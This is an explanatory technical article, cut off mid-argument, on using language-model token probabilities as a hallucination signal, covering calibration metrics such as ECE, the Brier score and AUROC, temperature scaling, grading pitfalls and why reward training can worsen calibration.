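# Output probability as a hallucination signal: calibration and the effect of RLHF

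## Token probabilities, answer confidence and what calibration means

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it computes how probable each possible next token is. Researchers use these probabilities to help detect hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, because an answer to which the model gave a low probability is more likely to be one. This takes little extra computation, since the model has already calculated the probabilities, and it needs no outside database of facts. How reliable the signal is depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are right. Several research groups report that calibration worsens when developers train a model further on human preferences, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers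 still disagree about whether a detector needs calibrated probabilities or only ones that rank right answers above wrong ones, and about whether RLHF or some other stage of training causes the decline.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

At each step the network outputs one real number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

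$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Real vocabularies contain between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*), but this example uses four, with invented numbers. For the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", the logits for the first token of the answer are 4.0 for "George", 1.5 for "Mary", 1.0 for "Jane" and 0.0 for "Charles". Their exponentials are 54.6, 4.5, 2.7 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, 62.8, gives probabilities of 0.87 for "George", 0.07 for "Mary", 0.04 for "Jane" and 0.02 for "Charles". Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to all four logits would leave them unchanged.

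The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax; values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Suppose that after "George", the token "Eliot" has probability 0.95 and the rest is spread over names such as "Orwell" and "Sand", and that after "George Eliot", the marker that ends the answer has probability 0.80 and the rest is spread over continuations such as a full stop or a few words about the novel.

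The probability of the whole answer is the product of these conditional probabilities, 0.87 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.66. Software usually adds their logarithms instead, to avoid multiplying many small numbers. Here the sum is −0.14 − 0.05 − 0.22 = −0.41, and the exponential of −0.41 is 0.66.

The end marker is easy to forget. Without it, the product is 0.83, which is the probability that an answer *begins* with "George Eliot", whatever follows. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether papers include the marker, so two published "sequence probabilities" may be different quantities.

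### One number for a whole answer

A detector needs one number per answer, and the obvious way to get it is to multiply the token probabilities, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. A two-token answer with 0.9 on each token scores 0.81, while a ten-token answer with 0.9 on each token scores 0.35, even though none of its tokens is less probable. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) calls the negative of this average "perplexity", a word that other authors use only for its exponential.

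In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) interpret averaging as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length, which is roughly true only in some cases, and they say the practice has little theoretical justification. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single unlikely token, since nine tokens in a ten-token sentence may be grammar and only one the fact in question. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) therefore compute two scores for each sentence, the average and the value for its least likely token. The table compares the options on the answer above and on an invented ten-token sentence in which one doubtful name has a probability of 0.20 and every other token has 0.99.

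| Score | "George Eliot" | Sentence with one doubtful name |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Lowest token | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the doubtful sentence highest. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a single improbable token lowers the mean less than it lowers a product. The lowest-token score flags the name, but it flags an unusual adjective just as strongly. In "George Eliot", the end marker has the lowest probability, and it has no bearing on who wrote the book.

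Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this. The answer is a single letter, so the model's confidence in option B is the probability of "B" as the next token. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.15, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.03, the remaining 0.02 belongs to tokens that are not option letters, and an evaluator may rescale the four to add up to 1. Much of the research on calibration uses this format because it is convenient, although people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

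Free text raises a different problem because many strings can have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of France?" and a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the two strings that mean Paris add up to 0.9. The *Middlemarch* example has the same problem, since some of the 0.07 on "Mary" may be for the start of "Mary Ann Evans", Eliot's real name. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the general point that a token-level probability mixes variation in wording with doubt about meaning.

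An answer can be worded in too many ways to list them all and add up their probabilities, so researchers ask the model the same question repeatedly, group the answers by meaning and count how many fall in each group. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group two answers together if a second language model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question. They then compute semantic entropy, $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the estimated probability of meaning $c$. It is zero when all samples have the same meaning and grows as their meanings vary more. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 over strings and 0.33 over meanings.

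Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a simpler quantity called semantic confidence, which is the share of samples that fall into the largest group. If eight samples in ten name George Eliot in one form or another, semantic confidence is 0.8. Counting also works when a company sells access to a model but withholds its token probabilities. However, it requires running the model ten or twenty times instead of once, and the grouping can introduce errors. For example, a judge that separates "1998" from "1 October 1998" treats the two answers as disagreeing when they may not.

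Two more scores come from asking the model about its answer. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when a prompt shows it a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. Verbalised confidence is a figure the model writes as text, such as "65%", and it need not match the model's token probabilities.

### Why a missing fact should lower the probability

Manakul and colleagues use two unfinished sentences to explain why a low-probability word can signal a hallucination. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentions Messi many times should put most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, so the distribution should be flat. The model still has to pick a word, so it picks one of many low-probability candidates, and the resulting statement is probably false.

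Repeated sampling can show the same thing without access to the token probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Probability is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is true. A distribution can be flat because several wordings are equally natural or because the question has many right answers, as with "Name a French city". A model can also assign high probability to a falsehood, such as a popular misconception. Pretraining fits the model to the text people write, so high probability means that text is typical, not that it is correct, as Aboulalaâ puts it. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, call the resulting error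 a high-confidence hallucination. Every sample repeats the error and entropy stays near zero, so no score based on the spread of probability will detect it.

### What counts as a hallucination

Papers define hallucination differently, which affects what a detector could catch. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of language model errors that excludes spelling mistakes, for example. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines them more narrowly as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or input. Under this definition, a model whose training data ended in 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, because the answer is wrong but consistent with its training data. It does hallucinate if it describes a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed. *HalluScore* (2026) classifies a wrong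 answer as an "error" rather than a hallucination if the model hedged it, because a hedged answer is not presented as fact.

Farquhar and colleagues draw the most relevant distinction for the probability signal. They single out confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer KRAS G12C, which is right, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. They put errors that a model learned from bad data and repeats every time in a separate category. Low probability and disagreement between samples are symptoms of confabulation, so the signal can at best detect confabulations and not these learned errors.

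Experiments rarely separate these categories. The standard test compares a model's responses to a set of questions with reference answers and labels every mismatch a failure. Farquhar and colleagues also score their method this way, and acknowledge that the mistakes it has to predict include consistent ones, which it is not suited to detect. Most results on "hallucination detection" therefore show how well a method detects wrong answers, usually short ones to factual questions.

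### Calibration and the alarm threshold

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition on which most later work relies. Confidence is calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. A stricter definition applies the same test to every probability the model assigns, including those of options it did not choose. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes both definitions and uses the weaker one, which considers only the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues also focus on the weaker definition in their study of language models.

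Calibration is defined over a set of questions, not for a single answer, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on arithmetic. It also depends on the score used, so a finding that a model is miscalibrated is hard to interpret without knowing which score the researchers chose. In the Paris example, the string "Paris" has probability 0.5 and the meaning has probability 0.9. If answers like this are right nine times in ten, the model is calibrated by meaning but badly underconfident by string. A length-normalised score is a geometric mean of token probabilities, which is not the probability of any event, so there is no reason to expect it to equal the rate of correct answers, even if the model's token probabilities are perfect.

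A calibrated score is not necessarily useful. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard counterexample, a constant score. If a model is right on 60% of questions and assigns 0.60 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. That requires discrimination, the tendency of right answers to score higher than wrong ones. Discrimination can exist without calibration. If every right answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97, the scores rank the answers perfectly but are badly calibrated. Researchers measure calibration mainly with the expected calibration error (ECE) and discrimination with AUROC, while the Brier score reflects both.

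Whether a detector needs calibration or discrimination depends on how its operator sets the alarm threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs a firm ten times as much as having an employee check it. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in ten, so the firm should flag answers with confidence below 0.9. It can set this threshold without grading any answers, but only if answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If answers scored 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, three in ten of them are false and none are flagged. With good discrimination, the firm can still grade a sample of answers and move the threshold to where errors become rare enough. That threshold holds for one model and one kind of question, so the firm has to grade a new sample whenever either changes.

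### Base models and post-training

A *base model* is a model that has only been pretrained. It learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so experimenters usually put a few solved examples before the question they are testing.

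Everything after that is post-training. *Instruction tuning*, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same next-token loss to train the model on example instructions paired with good responses, many of them written by people, so that it learns to reply like an assistant.

In *RLHF*, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which response they prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the language model moves from its starting version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

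*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses a program instead of preferences to determine the reward. It checks whether the final number matches the known solution or whether the code passes its tests. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where such a check exists.

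A commercial assistant has normally gone through more than one of these stages. A difference in calibration between a base model and its released counterpart therefore reflects their combined effect, and does not by itself show that RLHF caused it.

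## How the match between probability and accuracy is measured

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. Suppose a model has answered 100 questions and its confidence scores took only three values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
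| Mean 0.81 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |

The model is overconfident in every group, so it is miscalibrated. It still has some discrimination, because its more confident answers are right more often.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while points below it show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence. The three points in the example, (0.95, 0.80), (0.75, 0.67) and (0.55, 0.50), are all below the diagonal, and the most confident group is furthest from it. OpenAI used these diagrams in its GPT-4 technical report to compare the model before and after post-training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) warns that the standard diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a point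 based on a few answers can look as important as one based on thousands.

Real confidence scores take so many values that two answers rarely share one. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins, which are ranges of confidence such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

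$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. With one bin for each group in the example, the gaps are 0.15, 0.083 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.50 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.083 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.11. Guo and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap, 0.15 in this example.

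Papers use the name ECE for slightly different quantities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes its ECE as an average of squared gaps, which would be 0.014 in the example. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, which gives 0.12. Two papers could therefore report 0.014 and 0.11 for the same set of answers.

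ECE also tends to be low when the questions are easy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1.00 and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of 0.03, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) calls such values deceptively low. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, ECE was below 1% before any correction on two datasets, where the classifiers' error rates were only about 2% and 3%. A difference in ECE between two benchmarks may therefore reflect how hard the questions are.

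### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The ten wrong answers in the top group contribute 9.0 of the example's total of 21.05. Dividing that total by 100 gives a score of 0.21. Lower scores are better, and a model that assigns 0.50 to every answer scores 0.25.

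The score splits into two parts. If a group of answers has confidence $p$ and accuracy $q$, its average squared error is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the confidence is exactly right, and it is small only when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero when $p = q$. In the example, the first term is 0.197 and the second is 0.014. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because stating the true frequency gives the best possible score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, count this as its advantage over ECE.

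Very different models can get the same Brier score. A model that is right on 70 of the 100 questions and always states 0.70 also scores 0.21. Its probabilities are calibrated but have no discrimination, because they are the same for right and wrong answers. The model in the table is overconfident but ranks its answers better than chance. The Brier score alone can't tell these two models apart, so an evaluator has to measure the ranking directly.

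### AUROC and accuracy among the accepted answers

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

The 70 right and 30 wrong answers in the example form 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,000 of them, and the two are tied in 700. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,000 + 350) / 2,100 = 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is why *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls it "indifferent to calibration".

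A more practical way to show the same ability is to rank the answers by confidence, accept only the top part, and plot accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered. If the firm using the model accepts only the answers at 0.95, coverage is 50% and accuracy is 80%. Adding the middle group raises coverage to 80% and lowers accuracy to 75%, and accepting every answer lowers accuracy to 70%. The curve also shows that a human reviewer with time to check 20 answers would find ten errors by taking the least confident ones and about six by picking at random.

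A common summary of this curve is the area under it, which in the example is 0.78, compared with 0.70 for a random order and 0.95 for a perfect one. Tian and colleagues label this area "AUC", which is easy to mistake for AUROC. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they report an AUC of 0.42 for GPT-3.5 when they estimate confidence by repeated sampling. An AUROC of 0.42 would mean that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence scores than right ones, but the area under the accuracy curve can be that low even with a useful ranking if the model gets most questions wrong.

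Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this kind of area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. A wrong answer at the top of the ranking lowers accuracy at every level of coverage, most of all when few answers have been accepted. In a ranking of 100 answers, an error in first place changes the area about seven times as much as one in fiftieth place. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all questions instead of the number accepted, which reduces that ratio to about two. On five of six datasets, this substantially changed the order of the confidence scores they compared. They also criticise AUROC for ignoring the model's overall accuracy. A more accurate model can have a lower AUROC than a weaker one even when fewer of its errors are accepted.

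### Which of the two a detector needs

Suppose a firm promises its customers that at most 5% of the answers it passes on unchecked are wrong, and assumes that answers the model gives with 0.95 confidence are right 95% of the time. It passes on 50 such answers, and ten of them are wrong, so the error rate is 20% instead of the promised 5%.

The firm then grades a sample of answers and relabels each group with its true accuracy, so that 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.75 becomes 0.67 and 0.55 becomes 0.50. ECE falls from 0.11 to zero, and the Brier score falls slightly, to 0.197. AUROC stays at 0.64 because the order of the answers has not changed, and the reviewer with time for 20 answers still finds the same ten errors. But the firm can now see that no group meets its 5% target, so it must either check every answer or relax that target.

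Output probability can work as a hallucination signal without calibration when it is used to rank answers for review, because ranking requires only discrimination. Setting a threshold with a promised error rate also requires calibration, either in the model's own scores or through a correction fitted to graded answers.

Calibration doesn't help users identify wrong answers unless the model also tends to give them lower probabilities than correct ones. A model that assigns 0.70 to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. An alarm that flags answers below 0.6 would flag none of its answers, and one set at 0.9 would flag them all.

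In real language models, too, calibration can improve more than discrimination. When Kadavath and colleagues asked models for P(True), the probability that a proposed answer was correct, adding more solved examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration, with a smaller gain in AUROC.

This matters for the evidence on RLHF because studies of hallucination detection and studies of calibration usually report different measures. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, mainly uses AUROC, while most work that follows Guo and colleagues reports ECE. A finding that post-training raised ECE therefore does not show that low probability has become worse at picking out wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, since a model can rank its answers well even when its probabilities don't match its accuracy. That objection is fair for the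 firm with the 5% promise, but the reviewer deciding which answers to read first needs only a good ranking.

### Temperature scaling

Relabelling every group needs enough graded answers in each one. Temperature scaling corrects all the scores with a single number. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, as in sampling, but does so to rescale the confidence of an answer the model has already given:

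$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The evaluator tries different values of $T$ on a set of questions with known answers that were not used in training, and keeps the value that minimises the average negative log-probability of the right answers. The same value is then applied to new questions without refitting it. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that fitted temperatures are usually above 1 because neural classifiers tend to be overconfident.

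In the example, each confidence $p$ can be treated as the probability of "right" rather than "wrong", with the logit $\log(p/(1-p))$. The three logits are 2.94, 1.10 and 0.20, and the best-fitting temperature is about 2.05. Dividing the logits by this temperature changes the confidences to 0.81, 0.63 and 0.52, and ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.02. It does not reach zero because a single temperature cannot fully correct three gaps of different sizes. Fitting and testing on the same 100 answers makes the result look better than it would on new answers.

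Guo and colleagues, who introduced temperature scaling for calibration, tested it mainly on image classifiers. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix of numbers raised the same network's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small set of graded examples. Temperature scaling assumes that the graded questions come from the same distribution as those the model will face later, so a temperature fitted on trivia may be wrong for arithmetic.

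Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number. This never changes which option is largest, so accuracy stays the same. With only two options, ranking questions by the probability of their top option also gives the same order as before, so AUROC does not change. With more options, that order can change. Suppose the logits for the four options of one question are 1, 0, −10 and −10, and for another they are 2.2, 0, 0 and 0. The top options have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.75. At a temperature of 2 these become 0.62 and 0.50, so the second question drops below the first. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC slightly on multiple-choice questions, though it is not designed to.

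### Bins, sample size and the options counted

A model's ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. The most common choice is equal-width bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1, but modern networks are usually so confident that most answers fall into the top one or two bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that on four-option questions the bins below 0.25 are almost empty. It instead uses 11 equal-count bins for 1,000 questions, so each bin's average is calculated from about 90 answers.

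Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose a model gives half of its answers with confidence 0.95 and half with 0.65, and is right on 80% of each half. In separate bins, each half shows a gap of 0.15. In one shared bin, the average confidence is 0.80, which matches the accuracy, so the gap is zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn that because of this cancellation a lower ECE may not reflect better calibration. They found that rankings of correction methods were more stable across different numbers of bins when each bin held the same number of predictions.

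ECE is especially sensitive to bin edges when models state their confidence in words, because they favour a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the stated confidence of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Most values were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, and switching from 10 bins to 20 changed ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each one holds few answers. Among 20 answers with a true accuracy of 80%, the observed share of right answers differs from 80% by about seven percentage points on average, just by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these differences don't cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated model appears miscalibrated. Roelofs and colleagues showed this by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier and measuring its ECE on samples of 200 with 15 equal-width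 bins. The measured ECE was systematically large even though the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and equal-count bins reduced it but did not remove it.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) found the same effect in random subsets of WinoBias, a 771-item language model benchmark for gender bias. Average ECE was 0.263 on subsets of 50 items and 0.240 on subsets of 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The second standard deviation is probably too low, since subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items overlap heavily. Even so, a difference of 0.03 between two models tested on 50 questions each could easily be due to chance.

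This bias should, if anything, make the harm from post-training look smaller. A small sample inflates the ECE of a well-calibrated base model more than that of an overconfident tuned model, which narrows the gap. So if both measurements use the same questions and bins, a large increase in ECE after tuning is unlikely to come from the bias alone.

Several methods reduce the problem. Roelofs and colleagues propose starting with two bins that hold equal numbers of answers and adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They assume that a dip is noise. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this procedure for all its measurements on language models. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a squared version of binned ECE is also biased, and that the bias becomes negligible in large samples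 only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

*V-ECE* (2026) avoids fixed bins by fitting a function that predicts accuracy from the model's outputs. For the usual version of ECE, which uses absolute gaps between probability and accuracy, this function only has to get right whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each point. Where it gets this wrong, the resulting error is proportional to the gap, so mistakes matter least where the model is close to calibrated.

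Another choice is whether to test only the top option or every option. On a set of four-option questions, a model might give its top option a probability of 0.95 and be right 80% of the time, with the remaining 0.05 spread evenly over the other three options. The gap for the top option is 0.15. Each of the other options has a probability of 0.017 and is right 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The average gap across all four options is 0.075, half the gap for the top option alone. With 100 options and the same 0.95 on the top one, the average gap would be 0.003, although the model would be just as overconfident about its answer. Nixon and colleagues describe this as tiny probabilities washing out the score, and suggest leaving out predictions below a cut-off such as 0.01. They still see a reason to test the other options, since a doctor may care about the second most likely diagnosis.

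Kadavath and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. They include every option in their calibration charts but calculate ECE using only the most likely one, so a curve close to the diagonal in a chart is not the same result as a low ECE.

### Grading free-text answers

All of these measures depend on answers being correctly labeled "right" or "wrong". Correct labels are nearly guaranteed for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers need a grader. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, a score originally developed for summaries, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer that scores below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, is labeled wrong.

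Grading answers by whether their ROUGE-L score against a reference passes a threshold penalises long answers. If the reference is "George Eliot", the response "Middlemarch was written by George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans" shares only two of its 13 words with the reference. Its ROUGE-L score is 0.27, so a grader with a threshold of 0.3 marks this correct answer wrong.

The harm from such mistakes depends on which answers they affect. If a grader marks ten correct answers in the running example as wrong, measured accuracy falls to 60% and ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.21, whichever ten they are. But AUROC drops from 0.64 to 0.52, close to chance, if all ten come from the group at 0.95. If they all come from the group at 0.55, AUROC rises to 0.79, which makes a mediocre detector look good.

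Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the second kind of mistake is common. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low confidence, and word-overlap graders tend to mark long answers wrong, so the detector and the grader agree for a reason unrelated to truth. They compared eight confidence measures under seven graders, on four datasets and with four models, and the ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Answer length alone was competitive as a detector under word-overlap grading but came last when another language model judged the answers. Grading mistakes unrelated to confidence do less damage because they can pull AUROC towards 0.5 but do not favour one measure over another.

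*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same detectors on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives AUROC for the average token log-probability, which the paper calls perplexity, and for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning between repeated samples. NQ-Open contains questions from Google searches.

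| Model and questions | Detector | ROUGE-L grading | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open | Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Perplexity | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Perplexity looks slightly better than semantic entropy for Mistral on NQ-Open when ROUGE-L grades the answers, but far worse when the judge model does. For Llama the choice of grader matters much less, and on TriviaQA the judge's labels make both detectors look better. ROUGE-L therefore distorts the results, but it does not always inflate them.

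The same study compared both graders with human judgments on 200 of Mistral's answers, each labeled by three annotators. The annotators agreed with 74% of the judge model's "wrong" verdicts but only 40% of ROUGE-L's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

Researchers now often use a language model to judge whether answers are correct. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decide whether an answer matched the reference, and *DRIFT* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, takes its labels from GPT-4o. Santilli and colleagues recommend using a judge model but advise checking it against human labels before using it on a new task. They also warn against using the same language model to grade the answers and compute the confidence, because its errors could then appear in both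 and inflate the detector's score.

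## Why pretraining favours calibration and reward training does not

Pretraining penalises a model whenever its probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. RLHF and related methods raise the probability of responses that score well, and the distribution with the best score is usually more concentrated than the calibrated one. These two objectives account for most of the difference in calibration. The same mathematics explains why even a calibrated model produces false statements, and why it can still help to flag them.

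### Log loss and true frequencies

Suppose that after a certain context, the training text continues with token A 70% of the time and with token B 30% of the time. A model that gives A the probability $p$ has an average loss of

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p).$$

The slope of this function is zero only at $p = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.61. The loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $p = 0.9$. Putting all the probability on A would make the loss infinite as soon as B appeared.

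The same holds for any number of tokens. If $q_v$ is the true frequency of token $v$ in a context and $p_v$ is the model's probability for it, the average loss is

$$-\sum_v q_v \log p_v = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v + \sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{p_v}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the text, which the model cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and the model's probabilities. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Aboulalaâ adds that log loss is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the token that occurred. This allows the loss for a document to be written as a sum over its tokens, so fitting the next-token probabilities also fits the probabilities of whole passages.

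This argument describes an ideal model. No real network can represent the distribution of human text exactly, and the closest distribution it can represent need not be calibrated. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found to be overconfident were also trained on log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on unseen data starts to rise, while developers of language models monitor that loss and stop before it rises. Their explanation for calibration in language models assumes only that training has used up the easy ways to reduce the loss, not that the model is perfect.

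### Calibration over classes of meaning

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by scaling down every string with the most common meaning until they add up to 0.6, and scaling up all other strings until they add up to 0.4. The average loss would fall by

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} = 0.023.$$

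The strings within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the model's choice of wording doesn't suffer.

Nakkiran and colleagues formalise this as a theorem. They start with a function $B$ that sorts all possible answers into finitely many classes, either by meaning or in any other way. A model is calibrated with respect to $B$ if, among questions where its most probable class has probability $c$, the reference answer belongs to that class for a fraction $c$ of the questions.

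They then define a family of adjustments. Each adjustment uses a function $\tau$ that maps the top class's probability $c$ to a number between −1 and 1. It multiplies the probability of every string in that class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales the probabilities of all strings to add up to 1. In the example, $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$ lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6. According to the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to $B$ on a given distribution of questions if and only if no adjustment in this family lowers its average log loss on that distribution. They call this condition on the loss local loss optimality.

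A short calculation shows why the two properties are equivalent. Let $y$ be 1 if the reference answer is in the top class and 0 otherwise. As an adjustment is gradually switched on, the loss initially changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - y)\bigr].$$

If the model is calibrated, $y$ averages $c$ at every level of confidence, so this rate is zero for every choice of $\tau$. The loss is convex in the strength of the adjustment, so a zero rate means the loss is already at its minimum. If the model is overconfident at some level, a small negative $\tau$ at that level reduces the loss. The paper also proves that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally optimal.

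This equivalence is proved, but it doesn't establish that any trained model has either property. The explanation therefore needs two further steps, and only weaker versions of them have been proved.

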